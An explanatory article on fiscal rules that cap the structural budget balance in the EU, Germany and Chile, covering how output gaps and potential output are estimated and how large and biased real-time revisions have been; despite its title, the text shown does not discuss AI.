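# Fiscal Rules Based on Estimated Quantities: Output Gaps, Structural Balances and Lessons for AI Risk Limits

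## What is a structural balance rule, and what does it measure?

A fiscal rule is a standing numerical limit on a government's budget, written into a law, a constitution or a treaty so that it binds later budgets as well as the present one. The simplest version caps the deficit, the amount by which a year's spending exceeds that year's revenue, usually as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. A structural balance rule instead caps the deficit that the government would have run if the economy had been in its normal state. Accountants can calculate the ordinary deficit from the government's books, but economists have to estimate the structural one because it depends on what the economy would have produced under conditions that did not occur. Chile adopted a rule of this kind in 2001, the European Union in 2005 and Germany in 2009.

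### Why a plain deficit limit misfires

A government's budget balance changes with the economy even when policy stays the same. In a recession, tax revenue falls and spending on unemployment benefits rises, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel explains in *The structural budget balance limbo*. Both return to normal once output does. Economists call these changes automatic stabilisers because they leave households with more money in a slump and take more from them in a boom. A plain deficit limit does not adjust for them.

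Suppose a government with a deficit limit of 3% of GDP runs a deficit of 2% in a normal year, and its balance moves by half a point of GDP for every point by which output departs from normal. If output falls 4% below normal, the deficit widens to 4% without any new decision, and the government has to cut spending or raise taxes by 1% of GDP during the slump to comply. If output instead rises 4% above normal, the deficit disappears, and the government may add spending worth 3% of GDP when the economy least needs it. Economists call both responses procyclical because spending more or taxing less in booms, and doing the reverse in slumps, amplifies the cycle.

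The European Union began with such a limit, capping the headline deficit (the deficit before any adjustment) at 3% of GDP. Duarte, Maria and Sazedj (2021), in *Cyclical outputs and structural budget balances*, a study from Portugal's central bank, judge that the limit gave governments too little reason to improve their finances in good years and did not stop them from using temporary measures just to meet it.

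A structural limit lets the deficit widen in a slump by the amount the slump adds to it, and requires it to shrink in a boom by the amount the boom takes off it. Under a structural limit of 2%, the government in the example could run a deficit of 4% in the bad year and would have to balance its budget in the good one. In *Structural Balance Policy in Chile*, Rodríguez, Tokman and Vega (2007) of Chile's Budget Office describe how the rule works in practice. The government estimates the revenue it would collect without the effect of the cycle, limits its spending to what that figure allows, saves the surplus in good years and draws on it in bad ones.

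### The quantities in the formula

Potential output is the output an economy could sustain without rising inflation. Germany's *Article 115 Ordinance* (Bundesfinanzministerium, 2010) defines it slightly differently, as the GDP an economy can achieve when it uses labour and capital at normal capacity. Chile calls its version trend GDP. No survey or set of accounts records potential output, so economists infer it with statistical models from data on output, labour and capital.

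The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential output. It is negative in a slump and positive in a boom.

The semi-elasticity is the change in the budget balance, in points of GDP, when the output gap changes by one point. Mourre, Astarita and Princen (2014), in *Adjusting the budget balance for the business cycle*, a paper by European Commission staff, put the average for EU countries at 0.50, with a range from 0.31 to 0.65. Most of that half-point comes from the spending side. Tax receipts fall in a recession, but roughly in step with GDP, so revenue as a share of GDP barely changes. Spending on pensions, salaries and most other items stays about the same, so it becomes a larger share of a smaller GDP. If a government spends half of GDP and GDP falls by 1%, that share rises by about half a point with no increase in spending.

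The remaining adjustment is for one-off items. Bruegel gives the examples of a bank rescue, which makes one year's deficit look worse than the underlying position, and a temporary tax, which makes it look better.

The structural balance is what remains after the removal of the cycle and the one-off items. With every term as a percentage of GDP, and a deficit counted as a negative balance:

structural balance = budget balance − (semi-elasticity × output gap) − one-off items

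To calculate the structural balance, Commission economists first subtract the cyclical component, the product of the semi-elasticity and the output gap, from the budget balance. This gives the cyclically adjusted balance, from which they then subtract one-offs. According to Mourre and colleagues, the International Monetary Fund, the European Central Bank and most national governments in the EU use the same method. Mourre and colleagues favor it because it is simple and policymakers can follow it. Chile removes more than the effect of the ordinary business cycle, because its revenue from copper and, more recently, lithium swings with world markets.

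### A worked example

Suppose an economy produces 980 in a year and economists put its potential output at 1,000. The government runs a deficit of 3% of GDP, there are no one-off items, and the semi-elasticity is 0.5. The output gap is (980 − 1,000) ÷ 1,000, or −2%. The cyclical component is 0.5 × −2%, or −1% of GDP, so the slump accounts for one percentage point of the deficit. Subtracting the cyclical component from the budget balance of −3% leaves a structural balance of −2%, or a structural deficit of 2%. If the law allows a structural deficit of 2%, the government has complied.

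Two years later the economy has not recovered as the forecasters expected, and they conclude that output in the original year was closer to its normal level than they had thought. They now put potential output for that year at 980, so the gap and the cyclical component both become zero and the structural deficit becomes 3%. This puts the government over its limit by one point of GDP, even though spending and taxes have not changed and the headline deficit is still 3%. If the forecasters had instead raised potential output to 1,020, the structural deficit would have been about 1%, and the government would have appeared unusually prudent.

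The real-time estimate is the figure available when the government made its decision, and the revision is the difference between a later figure for the same year and that estimate. With a semi-elasticity of 0.5, each point of revision to the output gap moves the structural balance by half a point, which is about the total structural deficit that several current rules allow.

### The main rules and their limits

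In 2005, governments amended the Stability and Growth Pact, the EU's rules on national budgets, to include structural balances. Each country received a medium-term objective, a target for its structural balance, and a country short of its objective had to improve its structural balance by a minimum amount each year. Larch and Turrini (2010), in *The Cyclically Adjusted Budget Balance in EU Fiscal Policymaking*, note that after the reform every key requirement on governments applied to figures that excluded the effects of the economic cycle and one-off measures.

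In response to the euro area's debt crisis, 25 EU governments agreed to a stricter version in March 2012 by signing the *Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance in the Economic and Monetary Union*, whose budget chapter is known as the Fiscal Compact. They promised to write a structural deficit limit into national law, preferably at constitutional level, and to create a mechanism that triggers corrective measures automatically. A country that fails to do so and then ignores a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice can be fined up to 0.1% of its GDP.

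Germany had already added a borrowing limit, known as the debt brake, to its constitution in 2009. The current text is in Articles 109 and 115 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, as published by the Stability Council. To adjust the limit for the economic cycle, the finance ministry multiplies the output gap by a budget sensitivity, the federal counterpart of the semi-elasticity, and raises or lowers permitted borrowing by the result. According to Rietzler and Truger (2019), the brake has fully bound the federal government since 2016, and the states were to follow in 2020.

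Chile's rule started as a voluntary government commitment. Congress gave parts of it legal force in 2006, but under the law each government still sets its own target. The Autonomous Fiscal Council, Chile's independent fiscal watchdog, reported the current targets in CFA (2026).

| Rule | Began | Limit on the structural balance | Later changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medium-term objectives | 2005 | A separate target for each country | No longer the basis of yearly EU checks since 2024 | Duarte and colleagues |
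| Fiscal Compact | Signed 2012 | Deficit of at most 0.5% of GDP; up to 1.0% where debt is well below 60% of GDP and long-term risks are low | EU law took over its substance in 2024 | EUR-Lex |
| Germany's debt brake | Adopted 2009, first applied to the 2011 budget | Federal borrowing of at most 0.35% of GDP after the cyclical allowance; zero for the states | Since March 2025 the states together may borrow 0.35%, and defence and related spending above 1% of GDP is exempt | Stability Council; Rietzler and Truger |
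| Chile's rule | 2001 | Surplus of 1% of GDP at the start, 0.5% for 2008 | Target is now a deficit of 2.6% for 2026, falling to 1.5% by 2030 | Rodríguez and colleagues; CFA |

Two of these rules now constrain actual budgets less. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the effective coordination of economic policies* (2024) moved the EU's yearly checks to net expenditure, which is roughly government spending minus interest, cyclical unemployment costs, one-offs and revenue from new tax measures. Countries may still keep the structural balance in their national rules. In Germany, the March 2025 exemptions and a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate now matter more than the 0.35% limit. The Bundesbank's *How the debt brake could be developed further* projects that the structural deficit of the whole German public sector will reach about 4% of GDP by 2027.

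### A precise limit on an uncertain number

The limits in the table are set to a tenth or a hundredth of a point of GDP, and some are backed by courts and constitutions. The structural balance cannot be measured that precisely, and the legal texts mostly leave its calculation to others. Article 3 of the Fiscal Compact defines it as the cyclically adjusted balance net of one-off and temporary measures, but gives no method for the cyclical adjustment. Under the same article, "significant observed deviations" from the target trigger a correction mechanism, although the structural balance cannot be observed.

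In Germany, the limit is legally harder to change than the method for calculating the structural balance. The 0.35% limit is in the constitution, so changing it takes a constitutional majority. Schuster, Krahé and colleagues point out in *The cyclical component of the debt brake* that ordinary law governs the cyclical allowance. The finance ministry's ordinance adopts the EU's method for estimating potential output and uses the EU's elasticities to calculate the budget sensitivity. The Output Gap Working Group, a committee of officials from the member states, approved the 2014 update of those elasticities before a more senior committee endorsed it. The update raised some countries' semi-elasticities by as much as 0.15. With an output gap of −2%, a change of 0.15 moves the structural balance by 0.3 points, nearly as much as Germany's entire federal limit. The Commission's economists updated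 the figures again in 2019.

The output gap is the larger source of doubt. Duarte and colleagues calculated Portugal's structural balance for 1999–2018 using five different estimates of the gap, while keeping GDP, the one-off items and the semi-elasticity the same. Three of the estimates came from the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, and two from models by central bank economists. On average, the highest and lowest results for a year were 1.5 percentage points of GDP apart, three times the deficit that the Fiscal Compact normally allows. The results for the change from one year to the next were much closer, with an average spread of 0.3 points, so the choice of estimate is less of a problem for a rule that requires only yearly improvement than for one that sets a level.

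Mourre and colleagues at the European Commission call the method's drawbacks well known. They name two sources of error, measuring potential output in real time and estimating the elasticities, and add that the combined error is hard to measure, especially when the decision is made.

Chile provided another example in 2026, this time through a change of method. In June the Autonomous Fiscal Council reported that the Budget Office expected a structural deficit for the year of 3.7% of GDP under the method then in force and 2.8% under a proposed replacement. The two estimates were 0.9 percentage points apart for the same projected budget. The government had framed its target of 2.6% with the replacement in mind. The finance ministry adopted the new method on 2 July, in the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Aprueba metodología, procedimiento y publicación del cálculo del Balance Estructural* (2026). By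 the middle of that month, according to USS (2026), a review from Universidad San Sebastián, the official estimate for 2026 was 2.6%, equal to the target.

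## How is potential output estimated, and why do the newest figures change most?

*Methodologies for Estimating the Output Gap with an Application to Cyprus* (Polycarpou, 2015) sorts the many methods for estimating potential output into two groups. Statistical methods fit a smooth path to the GDP figures and need no economic theory. Structural methods start from a theory of what determines output, usually a production function, which is an equation that links output to the labour and capital used to produce it. The European Commission used a statistical filter until 2002 and then switched to a production function, according to *An assessment of the relative quality of the Output Gap estimates* by Mc Morrow, Roeger and colleagues.

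### The Hodrick-Prescott filter

The Commission's old filter takes its name from the economists Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott. It splits the logarithm of GDP in each period, y, into a trend, τ, and a remainder, which economists read as the output gap. GDP can be split in any number of ways, so the filter picks the trend that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

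The first term adds up the squared gaps between output and trend, and it is smallest when the trend follows output exactly. The second adds up the squared changes in the trend's growth rate, and it is smallest when the trend is a straight line. The number λ sets how much weight the second term gets. If λ is zero, the trend equals output and there is never a gap. If λ is very large, the trend is almost a straight line and every departure from it counts as a boom or a slump.

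The user chooses λ. The usual value for quarterly data is 1,600, which amounts to assuming that the standard deviation of cyclical swings is 40 times that of quarter-to-quarter changes in trend growth. For annual data, 6.25 and 100 are both common, and they can give noticeably different gaps for the same country and year.

### The European Commission's production function

The Commission's present method builds potential output from its ingredients. Havik, Mc Morrow and colleagues described it in 2014 in *The Production Function Methodology for Calculating Potential Growth Rates & Output Gaps*, and officials run it with software that Blondeau, Planas and Rossi document in *Output Gap Estimation Using the European Union's Commonly Agreed Methodology*. The equation is:

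potential output = trend productivity × (trend labour)ᵅ × (capital stock)¹⁻ᵅ

The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%. The Commission sets it at about 0.65 for every member state, close to the share of wages in national income.

Capital is the easiest input to estimate. The method counts the whole existing stock of buildings and machines, without smoothing, on the assumption that an economy at its potential would use all of it.

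Trend labour is the number of hours people would work in normal conditions. Commission economists multiply the working-age population by the trend share of people in the labour force, the share of the labour force that would have a job in normal times, and trend hours per worker. The share with a job depends on the non-accelerating wage rate of unemployment (NAWRU), the estimated unemployment rate at which wage growth stays steady. No survey measures the NAWRU, so economists use a model to infer it from wages. If unemployment falls and wage growth picks up, the model attributes part of the fall to an overheated labour market and places the NAWRU above the actual rate.

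Estimates of trend productivity start from total factor productivity, which is actual output divided by what the labour and capital in use would account for. It rises with better technology, but also in a boom, when firms run their machines for longer. In 2010, the Commission added data on firms' capacity use to separate the two effects, according to *Robustness of the Trend-Cycle Decomposition of Total Factor Productivity in EUCAM* by D'Auria, Planas and colleagues. The paper still describes trend and cyclical productivity as "notoriously difficult to disentangle in real-time".

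Revising the NAWRU alone can change a country's estimated structural balance. Suppose the Commission first estimates the NAWRU at 8% for a given year and later revises it to 10%. The estimated share of the labour force employed in normal times falls from 92% to 90%, which lowers trend labour by about 2.2% and, with α at 0.65, potential output by about 1.4%. The estimated output gap then rises by about 1.4 points. With a semi-elasticity of 0.5, the structural balance worsens by about 0.7 points of GDP, more than the 0.5% deficit that the Fiscal Compact normally allows.

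The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses a similar equation that leaves housing out of the capital stock and measures productivity as the efficiency of labour, according to *The OECD Potential Output Estimation Methodology* (2019). OECD economists estimate trend unemployment with a Kalman filter, which updates its estimate of an unseen quantity with each new observation, and they smooth other components with the Hodrick-Prescott filter. A production function shows which ingredient moved potential output, but it requires economists to filter several series instead of one.

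### Why the newest year is the hardest

When economists filter a long series, the trend for a year in the middle draws on the years before and after it. If output dropped and then recovered, the recovery keeps the trend up. The newest year has no later years to draw on. A 4% fall in output may be the start of a temporary recession, which leaves potential output unchanged and the gap at −4%, or it may be a lasting loss, which lowers potential output by 4% too and leaves no gap. The GDP figures are the same in both cases until more years have passed. Economists call this the end-point problem.

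The Hodrick-Prescott filter uses a fixed formula to divide a change in output between the trend and the gap, whatever caused the change. With λ at 1,600 and a long series, the newest quarter has a weight of about 20% in the estimate of its own trend, against about 6% for a quarter in the middle. A sudden 4% fall in the newest quarter therefore lowers that quarter's estimated trend by about 0.8% and its output gap by about 3.2 percentage points. Forecasters often add their own forecasts for the next few years to the series before filtering it. This helps if the forecasts are good, but the estimate for today then depends on them too.

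A simplified example shows how much estimates of potential output can change. Suppose output over eight years is 100, 103, 106, 109, 112, 104, 104 and 104, and potential output is estimated as the straight line that best fits the data available so far. At the end of year 5, the line passes exactly through all five points, so the estimated output gap is zero. Each later year of data makes the line less steep and lowers the estimate of potential output in year 5, even though the output figure for that year is still 112.

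| Data available up to | Estimated potential output in year 5 | Output gap in year 5 | Change in the year-5 structural balance since the first estimate (points of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 112.0 | 0.0% | none |
| Year 6 | 107.8 | +3.9% | −1.9 |
| Year 7 | 106.1 | +5.5% | −2.8 |
| Year 8 | 105.4 | +6.2% | −3.1 |

The last column uses a semi-elasticity of 0.5. A government that balanced its budget in year 5 had an estimated structural balance of zero at the time, but three years later the estimate for the same budget is a structural deficit of 3.1% of GDP. More than half of the revision comes with the first new observation, which is why the newest figure in any published series is the least reliable. Methods used in practice let the trend change, so their revisions are usually smaller, but the Commission's estimates for several countries moved in the same direction after the 2008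 crisis.

The later estimate may be wrong. A banking collapse in year 6 may have destroyed real capacity, and the economy could have gone on producing 112 if the collapse had not happened. A straight trend line cannot show a sudden loss, so it spreads the loss back over the good years and makes a sound economy look overheated in hindsight. A revision measures the early estimate's error only if the later estimate is closer to the truth.

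### Eight methods on American data

*The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2002) is the most cited test of how large these revisions are. Orphanides and van Norden assume that revisions bring an estimate closer to the truth, so they treat the size of the revisions as a lower bound on the error in the original estimate.

A published gap can change for three reasons. Statisticians correct the GDP data. Economists re-estimate the parameters of the model, such as the average growth rate of the trend. And new observations show whether a past change lasted, which shifts the estimate even if the old data and the parameters stay as they were. To tell these apart, as they explain in the working-paper version of 2001, Orphanides and van Norden calculated the gap for each quarter from 1966 to 1997 in up to four ways:

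- The real-time estimate uses only the GDP figures published by that quarter, errors included.
- The quasi-real estimate uses the corrected figures as they stood in early 2000, but stops the series at that quarter.
- The quasi-final estimate also stops there, but takes its parameters from the whole period.
- The final estimate uses everything.

The change from the real-time to the quasi-real estimate shows the effect of data corrections, the change from quasi-real to quasi-final shows the effect of changes in the parameters, and the change from quasi-final to final shows the effect of hindsight. The quasi-final estimate exists only for the four models that estimate the trend and the cycle together.

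They applied this procedure to eight methods. Three fit a trend to output: a straight line, a line with a break in 1973, when growth slowed, and a quadratic curve. The fourth was the Hodrick-Prescott filter. The Watson and Harvey-Clark models treat trend and cycle as unobserved quantities that follow their own equations. The Kuttner and Gerlach-Smets models add a Phillips curve, an equation linking the gap to inflation.

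| Method | Typical size of the final gap (standard deviation, %) | Typical size of the revision (root mean square, points) | Share of quarters in which the real-time and final gaps had opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 49% |
| Line with a break | 2.58 | 1.78 | 22% |
| Quadratic curve | 2.72 | 2.91 | 35% |
| Hodrick-Prescott | 1.65 | 1.83 | 41% |
| Watson | 2.37 | 2.78 | 42% |
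| Harvey-Clark | 2.17 | 1.82 | 34% |
| Kuttner | 3.63 | 3.97 | 49% |
| Gerlach-Smets | 1.95 | 2.17 | 41% |

For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. The line with a break did best, but Orphanides and van Norden had supplied the break date, assuming that by 1977 an economist would have accepted a break in 1973. The Hodrick-Prescott filter's revision of 1.83 points would move a structural balance by about 0.9 points of GDP at a semi-elasticity of 0.5.

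The revisions also faded slowly, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.96 between one quarter's revision and the next. An estimate that was too low therefore stayed too low for years, and averaging over a few quarters would not have helped much. Around the peaks of US business cycles, every method underestimated the gap in real time, seven of the eight by more than 1.5 points on average. Underestimating the gap at a peak is especially harmful under a fiscal rule, because the boom looks like normal times and the government is free to spend the extra revenue.

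Data corrections were usually not the main cause of the revisions. For the Hodrick-Prescott filter, they had a typical size of 0.66 points, against 1.60 for the arrival of later observations. The two partly offset each other, so they do not add up to the total. The largest of the other causes varied by model. In the Kuttner model, re-estimated parameters accounted for 2.82 points and hindsight for 0.60, while in the Harvey-Clark model, hindsight accounted for 1.44 and re-estimated parameters for 0.37. The Gerlach-Smets model was an exception, with data corrections (2.05) about as large as the effect of re-estimated parameters (2.09). Orphanides and van Norden concluded that better GDP statistics would not make real-time gaps reliable, because most of the problem lies in estimating the trend at the end of the series.

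Adding inflation data did not reduce revisions either, although in principle it should help, because rising inflation is a sign that output is above potential. The Kuttner model, which adds inflation to the Watson model, has eight more parameters to estimate, and its revisions were larger. The same problem can affect other multivariate filters, including the one Chile has adopted, because each extra series adds information about the gap but also parameters that can shift.

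Official estimates that combine judgement with models can also be revised heavily. Orphanides and van Norden compared their results with the gaps that Federal Reserve staff estimated in the 1980s and early 1990s. The typical revision to the staff estimates was 2.84 points, larger than the typical gap of 2.44 points.

*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?*, a paper from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, argues that an estimate published with a realistic margin of error can still be informative if later revisions stay within that margin. Orphanides and van Norden had run a similar check. For the Harvey-Clark and Gerlach-Smets models, the revisions were no larger than the models' margins of error implied, but those margins were so wide that they included a gap of zero in virtually every quarter. For the Watson and Kuttner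 models, the revisions were too large even for the margins. The argument is more relevant to a central bank, which can weigh a range, than to a fiscal rule that feeds a single number into a formula and compares the result with a limit.

### Newer methods and how economists tested them

Economists have since proposed many methods that they describe as more reliable, but some of the tests behind these claims are stricter than others. A true real-time test uses old vintages of the data, so that the estimate for each date relies only on what had been published by then. A quasi-real test is easier to run because it takes today's corrected series and cuts it off at successive dates. It leaves out the effect of data corrections, which makes a method look more reliable than it is. In the American results, quasi-real revisions were 10 to 15% smaller than real-time ones for the Hodrick-Prescott filter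 and the three fitted lines and curves, a modest enough difference that quasi-real tests are still useful. A comparison that uses the whole series for every date does not test real-time reliability, however well the result fits history.

The Commission expected its new treatment of productivity to reduce real-time revisions, according to a box in the 2010 paper on the production function. Later staff papers tested other properties. Mc Morrow and colleagues compared how well the production function and the old filter tracked the euro area's business cycle. D'Auria and colleagues varied the assumptions that economists set in the productivity model before fitting it to data, and checked how much the split between trend and cycle changed. A method could pass either test and still produce large revisions.

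In 2018 the economist James Hamilton went further and proposed giving up the smooth trend. His method forecasts each quarter's GDP with a simple regression on four quarters of data ending two years earlier, and treats the forecast error as the cyclical part of output. Later data affect an earlier quarter's estimate only through the regression's coefficients, so the estimate barely moves if the series is long, though it can still move a good deal if the series is short. In the crude example above, the simplest version of the method forecasts output as its level two years earlier plus the average two-year change so far. The year-5 gap is then zero when the data stop at year 5, and about +4.8% once years 6 to 8 have pulled the average change down.

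Josefine Quast and Maik Wolters later modified the filter by averaging the errors of forecasts made four to twelve quarters ahead. The original's fixed two-year horizon exaggerates cycles of some lengths, mutes others and leaves a jagged trend that is hard to interpret as potential output. Quast and Wolters judged the new version by how well its real-time gaps forecast growth and inflation, and by how closely those gaps matched policy institutions' later, revised estimates. These tests are useful because small revisions alone are weak evidence of accuracy. A method that always reported a gap of zero would never need revising. But the comparison with official gaps assumes that the revised official figures are close to the truth, which is disputed.

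Hasenzagl, Pellegrino and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Economy in Real Time*, ran a real-time test on American data, using vintages that followed the actual pattern of releases and revisions. They estimated two versions of a model that links output, jobs, inflation, oil prices and surveys of expectations. Only one version included the official output gap from the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's budget analysts. The version without it produced better forecasts beyond the short term. In the Covid period, its gap was also revised less than the monthly gap implied by the Budget Office's figures. The evidence of smaller revisions comes from a single, very unusual episode, and Hasenzagl and colleagues derived the monthly Budget Office series with their own model, because the official measure is quarterly.

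*Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani, 2025) estimates the gap from 118 economic and financial series covering 2001 to 2024. Its model separates the few movements common to these series into lasting and temporary parts, and defines potential output and the gap from the corresponding parts of GDP. The estimated gap is close to those of the Commission and the International Monetary Fund until the recession of 2011–2012. After that it is higher, at about 2% of potential output from 2017 until the pandemic. On this estimate, the area's slow growth reflects weak potential rather than weak demand.

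Barigozzi and colleagues support their estimate with inflation forecasts, which were better than those from common alternatives, and examine its reliability in an appendix. Their main comparison with the official gaps uses the whole series to estimate every quarter, so it is made with hindsight. They assign part of the 2020 collapse to a Covid component that is separate from both potential output and the gap. Even with their large dataset, leaving out this adjustment changed the estimates throughout the sample, including years long before the pandemic. Another way of smoothing the trend lowered the gap in 2021 and 2022 from about 4% to about 3%, which changes the structural balance by half a point of GDP.

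The newest work uses neural networks. *Deep-π\** (Montes-Galdón, 2026), by a European Central Bank economist, calculates trend inflation, not trend output, directly from 122 published indicators. As with Hamilton's filter, later data change a past value only when the model is re-estimated. *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (Goulet Coulombe, 2021) trains a network on American data to forecast inflation and measures the gap as the part of the forecast that comes from jobs, production and national accounts. The network forecast inflation well, including the rise of 2021. But this gap is a general index of how stretched the economy is, and Goulet Coulombe points out that it is not the distance of output from a trend. A finance ministry therefore could not multiply it by a semi-elasticity and subtract the result from a budget balance.

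## How large were the revisions, and which way did they go?

Orphanides and van Norden measured revisions to the output gap, which is one term in the structural balance. The budget balance and GDP figures also change after publication. Economists in Spain, Portugal, Finland and Brussels have since measured revisions to the structural balance itself. For the boom years before the 2008 financial crisis, they found that the first estimates for EU countries were too favourable by more than 1% of GDP on average.

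### Fifteen countries, 2003 to 2015

*Real-Time Analysis of the Revisions to the Structural Position of Public Finances* (Burriel, González-Díez and colleagues, 2021), a study from Spain's central bank, uses every forecast that the European Commission published between spring 2000 and autumn 2020 for fourteen EU countries and the United Kingdom. For each country and year, it compares the first estimate published after the year ended, which came out the next spring, with the autumn 2020 estimate. A negative revision means that the budget was weaker than economists first thought. The comparison stops at 2015 so that every figure has at least five years of later estimates. Governments plan budgets before the year begins, so they also face forecast errors that this comparison leaves out.

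Revisions to GDP can distort such a comparison. The Commission first put Britain's 2009 deficit at 11.5% of GDP and later at 10.0%, although its estimate of the deficit in pounds fell by only 3%. Most of the difference arose because statisticians raised the GDP figure by 11%, largely because of a new accounting standard. To remove this effect, Burriel and colleagues divided both estimates of each balance by the latest GDP figure.

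The average revision to the structural balance was −0.55 points of GDP, and the median was −0.43. A quarter of the revisions were −1.14 points or worse, a tenth were −1.91 or worse, and the largest was −5.89.

Almost all of the optimism was in the estimates for the boom years of 2003–2007, for which the average revision was −1.29 points, compared with −0.09 for 2008–2015. The first estimates of the structural balance for the boom years were generally close to zero, so the fifteen countries as a group appeared to have little need to save. The average revision for those years ranged from zero in Germany to −4.5 points in Greece.

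About half of the average revision came from corrections to the budget figures themselves, which would have affected a plain deficit limit too. The average revision to the budget balance, excluding one-off items, was −0.27 points. In the boom years, the largest corrections of this kind were in Greece, Portugal, Belgium and Austria. The other half came from the cyclical component, which the Commission raised by 0.29 points on average, lowering the structural balance by the same amount.

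Corrections to GDP explain most of the average change in the cyclical component. Statisticians tended to raise their first figures for GDP growth in expansions and lower them in recessions, and expansions are more common. Revisions to potential output added little to the average because the Commission lowered its estimates for some years and raised them for others. Individual revisions could still be large, especially near turning points such as 2007 and 2014. The countries whose growth slowed most after 2007 had the largest cuts to their estimated potential output for that year.

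These results are compatible with the American finding that data corrections were usually not the main cause of revisions. Orphanides and van Norden measured the typical size of revisions, regardless of sign, whereas revisions of opposite sign cancel out in an average.

### Spain and Ireland in 2007

Spain entered the crisis with public debt of 35.8% of GDP, among the lowest in the EU, and a 2007 budget surplus of 2.2%. The Commission's first estimate put Spanish output that year 0.4% below potential, even after a long boom. The cyclical component was therefore −0.2% of GDP and the structural balance about +2.4%, slightly better than the headline surplus.

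The Commission later cut its estimate of Spain's potential output for 2007 by 3.9 points, which raises the output gap from −0.4% to about +3.5%. In the revised estimates for the boom years, each point of the gap accounts for about 0.53 points of the budget balance. The cyclical component for 2007 is therefore about 1.9% of GDP, which leaves a structural surplus of about 0.3%.

| Country | Structural balance for 2007, as estimated in 2008 (% of GDP) | Later estimate (% of GDP) | Revision (points) |
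|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | about +2.4 (Commission, spring 2008) | about +0.3 (from the Commission's autumn 2020 figures) | about −2.1 |
| Ireland | −1.5 or better (Commission, autumn 2008) | −1.5 (Department of Finance, April 2011) | zero or negative |

The later Spanish figure reflects only the change in potential output, not the smaller corrections to the budget and GDP data. The first Irish figure is an upper bound on the deficit. According to Burriel and colleagues, the Commission's autumn 2008 figures showed a structural deficit above 1.5% of GDP for 2007 in only five of the fifteen countries, and Ireland was not one of them. The later Irish figure comes from a table by Ireland's Department of Finance, published by the country's parliament, the Oireachtas (2011).

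The Irish table also shows a problem that revisions do not measure. The structural balance goes from +2.3% of GDP in 2006 to −1.5% in 2007, −7.3% in 2008 and −10.0% in 2010. If the estimates had removed the effects of the boom and the slump, the balance would not have fallen by 9.6 points between 2006 and 2008 without an equally large change in policy. The department made these estimates after three years of crisis, yet they still show a sizeable structural surplus for 2006.

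One likely reason is that the standard method adjusts the budget only for the output gap, while part of Ireland's tax revenue depended on a property boom. In *Does the structural budget balance guide fiscal policy pro-cyclically?*, a study of Finland, Kuusi (2017) points out more generally that public budgets can depend on asset prices that move only loosely with the business cycle. When such revenue disappears, the method counts most of the loss as a structural deterioration. An estimate that changes little between vintages can therefore still be a poor guide to how much a government can afford to spend.

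### Finland's boom and depression

Finland had a boom in the late 1980s and a depression in the early 1990s, when its trade with the Soviet Union collapsed. Its budget went from a surplus of about 7% of GDP in 1989 to a deficit of about 8% in 1993. The Commission's current method did not exist then, so Kuusi reconstructed what it would have shown.

He started from the data behind the Commission's autumn 2014 forecast. For turning points in the business cycle, including 1989, 1993 and 2007, he re-estimated trend productivity and the unemployment rate at which wage growth stays steady, using only the data up to each year. He kept the final figures for GDP and the deficit and used a semi-elasticity of 0.57. He then compared the results with estimates that used the whole period.

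At the three peaks around 1989, 2000 and 2007, the real-time structural balance was too high by about 1.3 points of GDP on average, although only two of the three errors were large. In the depression it was too low. In 1993 the real-time method would have classed about 60% of the deficit as structural, compared with about 35% in hindsight, a difference of two points of GDP on a deficit of about 8%.

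This was a quasi-real test, based on reconstructed estimates. In earlier work, Kuusi had checked the approach against the estimates the Commission published for 2006–2012. The output gaps differed by about half a point on average, which changes the structural balance by roughly a quarter of a point. The Commission's actual revisions could be just as large as the reconstructed ones. According to another study he cites, the estimate of Finland's 2007 output gap changed by about five points. At Kuusi's semi-elasticity, that would move the structural balance by nearly three points of GDP.

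The hindsight estimate is also open to dispute. The Commission's model of unemployment restricts the values of some of its parameters, and Kuusi argues that this makes the model treat too much 1990s unemployment as permanent. Removing the restriction raises the estimated structural balance by about one percentage point of GDP during that crisis.

### Were the errors random?

Burriel and colleagues found that the average revision was negative and that the revisions followed the business cycle. If the errors were random, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, whatever the state of the economy. Revisions to the cyclical component had a correlation of 0.54 with GDP growth and 0.82 with the output gap. Each extra point of growth in the first GDP figure was associated with an upward revision of about 0.2 points in the cyclical component. The Commission later revised down the cyclical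 component for 2009 and 2012–2013, when GDP fell, and this improved the estimated structural balance.

In this sample, upward revisions to the cyclical component when output was above potential were larger on average than downward revisions when it was below, so the optimism of booms and the pessimism of slumps did not cancel out.

Over time, biased errors change public debt more than random errors of the same size, because random errors partly cancel. Suppose a government aims for a balanced structural budget every year for ten years and meets the target each time on the first estimates. If the errors are independent and typically one point of GDP, their sum after ten years is typically about 3.2 points (the square root of ten), and it is as likely to reduce debt as to increase it. If every estimate is instead one point too high, the government ends up with 10 extra points of GDP in debt.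 With the average revision of −1.29 points for 2003–2007, a government that borrowed as much as the estimates seemed to allow would add about 6.5 points over those five years, before interest.

Unbiased errors can also take a long time to cancel if they persist for years, as they did in the American data.

The 75 observations for 2003–2007 are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they appear, because the fifteen countries shared one boom and one crash. They are closer to a single test than to 75 separate ones. Burriel and colleagues warn against projecting the result into the future if the period was exceptional. There is broader evidence that estimates are too optimistic at the top of a boom. Kuusi's reconstruction shows this for Finland, and Orphanides and van Norden's results show it for the United States. The Commission also lowered its estimates of structural balances for 2017 and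 2018, two years of expansion, although those figures had little time to be revised further before the study ended.

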